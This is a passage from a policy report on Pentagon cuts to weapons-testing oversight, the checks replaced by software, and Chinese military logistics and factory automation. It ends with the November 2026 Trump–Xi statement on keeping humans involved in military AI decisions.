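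DCAA also reorganized. CohnReznick's *Why DCAA's FY 2025 Report to Congress matters to federal contractors* describes new land, sea and air divisions that put auditors closer to the programs they review, and a move to earlier audits that rely more on data. Data analysis can help auditors decide where to look without replacing them. It is unclear whether AI has replaced any auditors or inspectors at either agency.

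The number of auditors also matters less if companies have to disclose less. The Truth in Negotiations Act requires contractors to give the government accurate cost data for large contracts when there is too little competition to set a fair price. The Pentagon wants to apply this law less often as competition grows, and to replace its special accounting standards with ordinary commercial ones. This should attract companies that find the rules too expensive. But according to the Pentagon's strategy, only five major prime contractors remain, down from 51 after the Cold War. When only one company makes a missile, the government still needs cost data because there is no competition to set a fair price.

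### Which checks went to software?

The table sorts the main changes by what takes the place of the old check. Several of the replacements are still plans.

| Check | Change | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's oversight of tests | Fewer staff and programs | The services' own oversight, or none |
| Advisory boards for fast-track programs | No routine meetings | Software that flags worrying data |
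| Review of program documents | Fewer people approve each one | AI tools, with a manager who approves |
| Physical tests | Fewer | Computer models and simulations |
| Contractors' cost data | Required less often | Competition |
| Studies comparing possible weapons | Shorter | Demonstrations of existing technology |

The boards are the clearest case of automation. The Pentagon plans to collect data on every middle-tier program's cost, schedule and performance, and to call a board only when a program appears to be in trouble. This human-on-the-loop arrangement for managers could work well for late or expensive projects, but it is less suited to finding hidden faults. If nobody tests a radio against jamming, the system has no bad result to flag, so the program does not appear to be in trouble.

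Simulation could replace more of the testing. A computer can simulate thousands of flights in different weather for the price of one real flight, and engineers can correct a design before anyone builds it. But a simulation can reproduce only the conditions its designers know about, and they need real tests to check its accuracy. The Pentagon's cuts included the staff who would compare simulated results with real ones.

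AI could help the remaining 45 people at DOT&E by reading test plans, comparing them with past failures and suggesting what the testers forgot. In an August 2026 letter, members of the Senate and House armed services committees asked Hegseth how the office would measure the success of work that "automation and artificial intelligence" might supplement, and how he would fill the gaps in expertise (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Hegseth's order had cut the staff without naming any tool to take over their work.

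### Rivalry, savings and smaller government

The wish to shrink government best explains the general staff cuts. In January 2025, the government offered months of paid leave to federal employees who agreed to resign. The offer was open to people throughout the government, including many whose work has no connection with China. The Pentagon then set out to cut its civilian staff by 5% to 8%, in line with a plan from President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), according to MeriTalk. It cut about 10%, though Steckler puts the loss at roughly 8%.

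DOGE also had a part in the test office cut. In August 2025, the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that DOGE had been involved in the internal review of redundancies. This is fairly strong evidence that a general campaign against bureaucracy affected the decision, but it does not show how much.

Saving money is a weaker explanation. If each of the 96 positions that Hegseth eliminated cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save $24 million, so most of the promised $300 million would have to come from contractors and other spending. Even the full $300 million is about 0.03% of the roughly $1 trillion that Congress gave the Pentagon for 2026. The administration has since asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which suggests that its main aim is not to spend less on defense.

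The clearest sign of rivalry is the November strategy's call to outpace adversaries. The May memo's reference to deploying weapons rapidly is vaguer. MeriTalk's *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reports that a Pentagon statement about the cut mentioned deterrence, but in the same sentence as efficiency. Nobody outside the Pentagon can separate these motives precisely. The cut would have been quite likely even without a rival, because the government was reducing staff almost everywhere. The extra money for testers and ranges makes more sense as a response to China than the cut does.

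Officials also disliked slow purchasing long before the present rivalry with China. Schwartz (2026), in *Department of War Acquisition Reform*, writes that the strategy's ideas are not new. Steckler cites a US Army history of attempts to reform defense buying between 1960 and 2009, which concluded that they had brought "only minor improvements." Officials wanted fewer reviews under many presidents and while facing several enemies. Competition with China may have given them the political support to act.

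### Did the old checks work?

Supporters of the reforms fairly complain that weapons programs take too long. Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, welcomed the change, writing that the United States can no longer take decades to deliver weapons and that China ought to be concerned. In its strategy, the Pentagon blames the delays on a "checklist mentality" and on too many technical officials who had authority over designs without enough expertise.

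GAO's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that testing problems are one reason the Pentagon has not developed weapons as quickly as it wants. Air Force staff working on a new training jet, for example, had trouble getting data in time and transferring large files. GAO recommended involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly as a design develops. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. These findings are a good reason to change how testers work, but they do not show that the Pentagon had too many people overseeing testers.

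The old system also did not prevent expensive failures. DOT&E existed throughout the F-35 program, which still ran more than a decade late and $250 billion over its expected cost. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013, but development and assessment delayed its use by six years. A series of accidents still grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up.

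DOT&E is not solely to blame for such failures, because it only reports on weapons, while other officials decide whether to buy them. If those officials ignore its warnings, the country pays for the tests and gets little in return. One could conclude that the office is not worth its cost, or that officials should take its warnings more seriously.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to modernize testing and oversight without eliminating them. He argues that weak testing can cause delay. Lockheed began testing the THAAD interceptor in 1995. After years of failed tests, it told Congress that rushed development was partly to blame. The first system entered service in 2008, 16 years after the contract. More recently, the Pentagon hurried to buy Switchblade attack drones whose first tests had been too limited, and the drones performed badly against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

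Ukraine has cut the approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That works for cheap drones a unit can throw away, but the US Army cannot treat a PAC-3 MSE interceptor this way. Steckler would therefore let troops test simple equipment in the field and keep close scrutiny for complex systems. He also wants specialists to attack AI systems as an enemy would, for example by corrupting their training data.

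His most important point for the race argument is that testing can build officers' trust in AI. In 2024, during fighting with Houthi forces off Yemen, a US warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Good test results might have persuaded the captain to install it. If officers refuse equipment they do not trust, a state that cuts testing to adopt AI faster could end up adopting it more slowly.

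The possible time savings are also limited. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for airplanes and 15% for guided weapons. If testing takes up the same shares of development time, eliminating every test would make development at most 1.27 times as fast for airplanes and 1.18 times as fast for guided weapons. The Pentagon has cut staff who oversee tests, and oversight accounts for only part of testing time.

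### What Congress has done

Congress has supported both faster buying and independent testing. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 includes parts of two bills to speed up purchasing. Section 904 of the act requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties and to pay for outside research support. Another provision calls for clearer guidance on the analysis the Pentagon must do before reducing its civilian workforce.

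Congress asked the Pentagon to report within 60 days of the 2026 spending act on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the Pentagon had not done so by May. In their August letter, the members of the armed services committees wrote that they had still seen no analysis to justify the cuts and urged Hegseth to reverse them. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, had called the move "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it.

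GAO has suggested that lawmakers consider whether DOT&E's legal duties should include middle-tier programs. This would close the most obvious gap, because the services could no longer avoid the office by choosing the faster route. It would also add to the office's work, so it would do little good without more staff.

### Effects so far

GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some of DOT&E's processes but reduced its ability to oversee weapons. It is unclear whether any weapon has reached troops sooner as a result. As of July 2026, there was no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the office would have caught before the reorganization. Such a case could take years to appear, since many of the weapons now in testing have not yet entered service.

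A count of reported faults would be a poor way to judge the change. Suppose ten new weapons each have a serious fault, and overseers used to catch eight of them. If a smaller staff catches only four, reported faults fall by half and the weapons seem to have improved, even though six faulty weapons now reach the troops instead of two.

Outsiders will also find it harder to compare one year with another, because by July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. The members of Congress asked the Pentagon to restore them, noting that the law requires a public version.

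## Military supply and arms plants in China

American officials often cite China when they ask for faster weapons buying or more AI in supply. Outsiders have trouble checking how far China has automated its military supply and arms production, because its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish nothing like GAO's audits. Most of the evidence comes from military newspapers, state media and arms makers, which have reasons to make Chinese automation look advanced but still usually describe people at work.

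### A sergeant in a smart warehouse

In early 2026, the military newspaper PLA Daily described a supply exercise by a brigade of the 82nd Group Army. Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian research center, translated part of the report. After an order arrived from higher command, Zhang Meng, the sergeant in charge of the warehouse, typed at a keyboard, and a screen showed where the parts were. A repair unit loaded them and drove to the "damaged" equipment.

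Every item in the warehouse has an electronic code, so the system can record when it enters or leaves. The system also warns staff when stocks run low. The brigade and several manufacturers compiled a troubleshooting manual for the same database, which helps soldiers repair more of their equipment themselves.

Software took over searching and record-keeping, while people still gave the order, ran the warehouse, delivered the parts and made the repair. PLA Daily compared the system to a "smart steward." Takshashila notes that the brigade's warehouse was not uncrewed, and takes the phrase as a hint of where the PLA wants to go. That may be right, but large retailers have tagged their stock electronically for about 20 years and still have people working in their warehouses.

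### The Joint Logistic Support Force

China created the Joint Logistic Support Force in September 2016 to run depots and regional support centers for all its services. Defense One's *Inside China’s nascent, AI-powered military logistics system* (2025) describes a three-layer plan in which sensors and item codes show what units have and need, software matches those needs to stocks and transport, and drones or ground robots complete the delivery.

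The three layers are at different stages:

| System | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shared warehouses | Lend tents, generators and other gear to visiting units | In use |
| Fuel sensors | Report tank levels continuously | In use, within a five-year program |
| Online ordering in Tibet | Combines units' orders and plans deliveries | On trial with field units |
| Delivery drones in Tibet | Supply troops where roads are missing or dangerous | In use, scale unclear |
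| Delivery drones elsewhere | Carry spare parts and ammunition | Exercises |
| Mule-200 tracked robot | Hauls ammunition alongside soldiers on foot | Demonstrations |

The shared warehouses save labor without robots, because units that borrow tents at a training base do not have to pack and haul their own. By late 2024, the prototype warehouses held more than 100,000 items and had handled nearly 80,000 loans, a modest number for armed forces of about two million people.

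Civilian companies also do some of the PLA's supply work. JD Logistics, which delivers for one of China's largest online retailers, reported in 2021 that it handled more than 60% of the orders on the PLA's online purchasing site. The PLA can therefore use fewer soldiers for supply while still depending on just as many people.

Most of the published drone deliveries took place in exercises. PLA Daily's *Guilin Joint Logistic Support Center deploys drones to improve battlefield support* (2020) describes a drone taking a diesel filter to a broken-down infantry vehicle in the mountains. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that a drone from the courier company SF Express delivered radar parts about an hour after the request. State television showed the 83rd Group Army dropping ammunition from a drone in 2023. Majumdar and Parakala (2023) found the same model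 for sale on a Chinese shopping site. Liu (2022), in *PLA Chinese Army Joint Logistics Support Force seeks logistics boost*, describes an event where hundreds of arms companies showed the support force their drones, which is evidence of interest rather than use.

The strongest evidence that China regularly uses drones for military supply comes from Tibet. Janes reported that the military district there was using drones to supply troops in places that vehicles could not reach or where an enemy could easily attack them. The source was again state television, and it is unclear how much the drones carry. By comparison, Ukraine counted 31,398 ground robot missions in October 2026.

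The PLA's reasons also resemble Ukraine's more than they resemble the race argument. Drones work better than trucks in the mountains because the roads are bad or missing, so the advantage comes from flying rather than from removing the driver. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its supply drones have had no real test against enemy jamming. Defense One notes that the shared databases that make supply more responsive in peacetime would become targets in a war. If an attack disabled the brigade's database, Sergeant Zhang would have to locate parts from memory.

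### What "dark factory" means

A dark factory, or lights-out factory, can run without lighting because nobody on the floor needs to see. People usually still control the machines from somewhere else.

Three workshops at Shenyang Machine Tool, a civilian manufacturer, now count as dark factories. In one of them, more than ten large machining centers run through the night while an inspector watches their temperatures and positions on a screen, according to Xinhua (2026), the state news agency. Each worker used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand. The workshop's managers say efficiency has risen by 50%. At a mine in the same province, Xinhua found staff controlling the whole process from two kilometers away.

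These are human-on-the-loop arrangements, with fewer people per machine. They are also part of a civilian industrial policy. China has more than 500 factories in the "excellent" class of its official smart-factory ratings, and in January 2026 several ministries issued a plan to spread AI through manufacturing. Shenyang Machine Tool received the "excellent" rating in 2025, a year after the plant that makes China's J-20 stealth fighter did.

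### The fighter plant "without workers"

The J-20 plant in Chengdu is the most widely repeated example of an automated Chinese arms factory. An article on the Chinese site zgm.cn calls it a smart factory without workers, where 128 automated vehicles deliver materials to the machines. The article also describes the dark factory as brightly lit at night and reports a 37% shortage of skilled technicians in the surrounding district, where much of China's aircraft industry is based.

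Foreign coverage made the claim more dramatic. Defence Security Asia's *China’s AI ‘Dark Factory’ Produces J-20 Stealth Fighters Almost Nonstop* describes production "without traditional manpower limitations." The article later says that the machines make structural frames for more than 21 hours a day, but that skilled staff are still essential for final assembly, inspection and fitting the aircraft's systems together. It also reports that human involvement has fallen by about 80% in parts of the plant. It attributes its account to Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, via the South China Morning Post.

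An 80% reduction in one stage can mean a much smaller reduction for the whole aircraft. If the frames used to take a quarter of the labor needed to build a J-20, for example, cutting that labor by 80% would reduce the total by 20%. The actual share is not public, and it is unclear whether the 80% refers to jobs, hours or physical effort.

Employment figures do not settle the matter. Stock Analysis' *AVIC Chengdu Aircraft Company Limited (SHE:302132)* lists 26,595 employees at the end of 2025, up from 3,394 a year earlier, but the increase reflects a merger rather than hiring. According to AVIC Chengdu Aircraft's first-quarter report, *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025), the company had merged with another business under the same owner and restated its accounts, which made its revenue for the first quarter of 2024 about 54 times as large. The maker of the J-20 is still a very large employer, but outsiders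 cannot check the 80% figure without earlier figures for the same workshops.

Rising fighter production is weak evidence of automation. Defence Security Asia puts J-20 output at 100 to 120 a year, from at least five production lines and about three million square feet of new industrial space. The added space and lines could explain the increase even if each aircraft took as much labor as before. FlightGlobal cites an estimate that China's state aircraft group could build at least 250 fighters of all types a year, while Lockheed assembles 156 F-35s, a gap that matters to the Pentagon whether people or machines do the work.

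### Rockets, drones and satellites

The evidence for other plants is mostly thinner. CGTN's *How advanced is manufacturing without lights?* (2026), a video caption from the state broadcaster, describes a fully automated factory at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which builds rockets, but gives no figures. Wong (2020) reported, based on the manufacturer's announcement, that an automated plant for CH-4 drones had opened. Its first batch of drones was for surveying and mapping.

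A robot arm that drills holes in the body of a military drone worked twice as fast as master technicians and produced no rejects, according to DroneXL (2025). DroneXL was summarizing a South China Morning Post report on a paper that the robot's developers published in a Chinese manufacturing journal. The retelling introduced some errors. DroneXL converts 0.1 millimeters to 0.04 inches, which is ten times too much, and lists an air-to-air missile among the drones. The drilling result is believable, since robots drill aircraft parts in many countries, but it covers only one task on one fuselage.

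The Xi'an Aerospace Propulsion Institute, which works on solid-fuel rocket motors, divides the production of ignition parts between machines and people. According to *Era of 24/7 unattended output is here*, Invest in China's version of a 2021 China Daily article, automated machines do the rough processing at night and experienced workers finish the parts during the day. The institute ran the machines around the clock because demand had grown quickly and it did not have enough people or equipment. DLA automated its purchases for a similar reason.

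Output can fall far short of what was announced, as it did at a satellite factory in Wuhan owned by CASIC, a state company that also makes missiles. Assembly Magazine's *Testing at Chinese Smart Satellite Factory Now Underway* (2021) reported that the plant would be able to make 240 small satellites a year, with production starting in March 2021. At full capacity it would have made 720 in three years, but by April 2024 it had made "more than 10," according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2024).

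The machines may have worked perfectly, because a lack of orders could by itself explain the low output. But an estimate based on the plant's planned capacity in 2021 would have overstated its output more than thirtyfold. The US Army's shell plant at Mesquite also looked impressive when it opened, and the public learned of its problems because American inspectors and reporters investigated. Similar problems at a Chinese plant could stay secret for much longer.

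### Loyal people or obedient machines?

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, and its larger units have a political commissar who shares authority with the commander. The Party could therefore keep people in supply work, or remove them, for reasons unrelated to the speed of the American military.

The case for keeping people is that the Party knows how to control them. It can promote them, watch them, make them report on each other and imprison them. Promotions and punishments have no effect on software, and the Party would also have to trust whoever wrote and maintained it. If one central system controlled every depot, a small group that gained access to it could cut off fuel and ammunition to the whole army, which would be much harder if the group had to gain control of commissars at a hundred depots at once.

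On the other hand, the Party has often had reason to distrust its officers. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The 82nd Group Army, which ran the smart warehouse exercise, is the successor to Xu's unit. Supply officers have a similar power on a smaller scale, because they can refuse to release the fuel that troops need to go far. A leadership that fears disobedience might prefer a depot that releases fuel automatically when the center sends a code. This motive is worrying for people who see human labor as a safeguard, because the leadership would want to eliminate the ability to refuse.

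Corruption gives the Party a more everyday reason to automate. McCauley told a US congressional commission that corruption had been a major problem in PLA supply and could harm combat operations unless the leadership at least curbed it. In 2015, a military court gave Gu Junshan, a former deputy head of the PLA's logistics department, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

The purges have since reached two former heads of weapons procurement. In 2024, the Party expelled former defense minister Li Shangfu for bribery. He had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's equipment. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, who had run that department before Li.

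Sensors and item codes can help detect small thefts. If inspectors measure a fuel tank once a month, someone who drains 200 liters has up to a month to alter the books. A sensor that reports continuously shows the loss the same day, unless the thief can tamper with it. Such a sensor is a simple version of the bribe-proof AI that Kulveit and colleagues expected governments to like.

Fuel sensors would not have stopped a corrupt head of procurement, who can choose the winning firm, write requirements that only one firm meets, or decide who else gets promoted. Automated buying could make such corruption easier to spread. Under DLA's old software, one price limit applied to tens of thousands of orders. An official who secretly controlled a setting like that could favor a friend's company every time without bribing any buyers.

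The purges could also slow automation. An officer who signs a large contract for new warehouse software might have to explain it to investigators a few years later, so not signing is safer. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened in PLA supply, because neither the investigators nor the officers discuss it publicly.

The PLA's new systems so far fit a middle course. They let commanders see more of what soldiers have and do, but soldiers still handle the goods. In the 82nd Group Army's exercise, the order to release the parts came from above, not from the sergeant or the software. A Party that distrusts both officers and machines can use each to check the other. If the software becomes reliable enough to decide what a unit needs, the leadership will have to decide whether it distrusts officers or machines more.

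JD Logistics, a commercial company, handles most orders on the PLA's purchasing site. This is evidence against the strongest version of the loyalty argument, which holds that the Party insists on politically reliable people at every step. But much of what armies buy online is probably ordinary, such as office supplies, and the Party may be stricter about missiles.

### How each side sees the other

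In the two-state game, a false belief about a rival could be enough to start a race. The J-20 plant shows how such a belief could form. A Chinese newspaper praised a workshop that makes frames with fewer people, and foreign articles exaggerated this into a claim that an AI builds stealth fighters around the clock. DroneXL went on to doubt, based on one drilling robot, that American drone makers could match China's pace.

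This does not show that such articles led the Pentagon to automate anything. American officials have classified intelligence and may know how many people work in Chengdu. The articles are more likely to affect public debate, where a member of Congress or a company selling robots can repeat their claims without checking them.

Chinese texts contain the same kind of argument about the United States that American officials make about China. China's 2019 defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority through new technology and new ways of organizing its forces, and said the PLA still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. The argument concerns military technology in general and does not mention depots or factory staff.

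Reporting on the J-20 links American actions more directly to Chinese production. According to the South China Morning Post, the PLA planned to deploy about 200 of the fighters because it needed more intensive training to cope with the growing number of American F-35s in the region. A plant can meet demand for more aircraft with robots, more workers or both, and the Chengdu plant seems to have also used more floor space.

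Wang Xianchun, who runs a production line at Shenyang Machine Tool, told Xinhua that the company had to go digital for the market and for the security of China's industry. China depends less on foreign suppliers if it can make its own advanced machine tools, which arms plants also use. This form of rivalry between states pushes China to make its own machines rather than to remove workers.

### The November 2026 talks

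President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, around the time of a summit of Pacific economies. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

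The two governments described the result differently. Trump said both countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That sounds broader than Bessent's version because it is not limited to military decisions, but it is also vaguer. Voice of America (2026) found no mention of the military agreement in the written statements released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

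Bessent's description of the agreement leaves unclear whether it covers supply. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI). Bessent then added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," a narrower phrase that may exclude supply.

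Taken literally, the first part could apply to an AI agent that picks a vendor for an engine component, since a military agency is making a decision. It would probably not apply to DLA's older purchasing software, which follows a price formula and is not superintelligence. The second part would leave out almost all purchasing and repair. Bessent's examples and emphasis were on military operations, so he more likely meant the narrower reading.

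Some supply decisions could still be major military actions. Suppose an AI system predicts a need for ammunition and sends trainloads of it to the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan. American analysts would see the trains in satellite images and might conclude that China was preparing to invade. The US Transportation Command also hopes to use AI to send supplies forward before units ask for them. If both sides did this automatically, each could respond to the other's shipments with more of its own. A person with authority to hold back a shipment would be useful even if the software correctly forecast what units needed.

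Production is further outside the agreement. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, as Bessent described it, does not limit how many robots drill fuselages, cast rocket motors or assemble drones, so both governments could automate every arms plant they own without breaking it.

Even for decisions the agreement covers, an inspector in a PLA warehouse could see a sergeant at a keyboard but not whether the sergeant ever rejects the software's recommendations. The promise could still have some effect without inspections if each government believed the other, but a single official's summary on television is not enough to establish that trust. The two governments could start by specifying which decisions they mean and whether these include moving ammunition.
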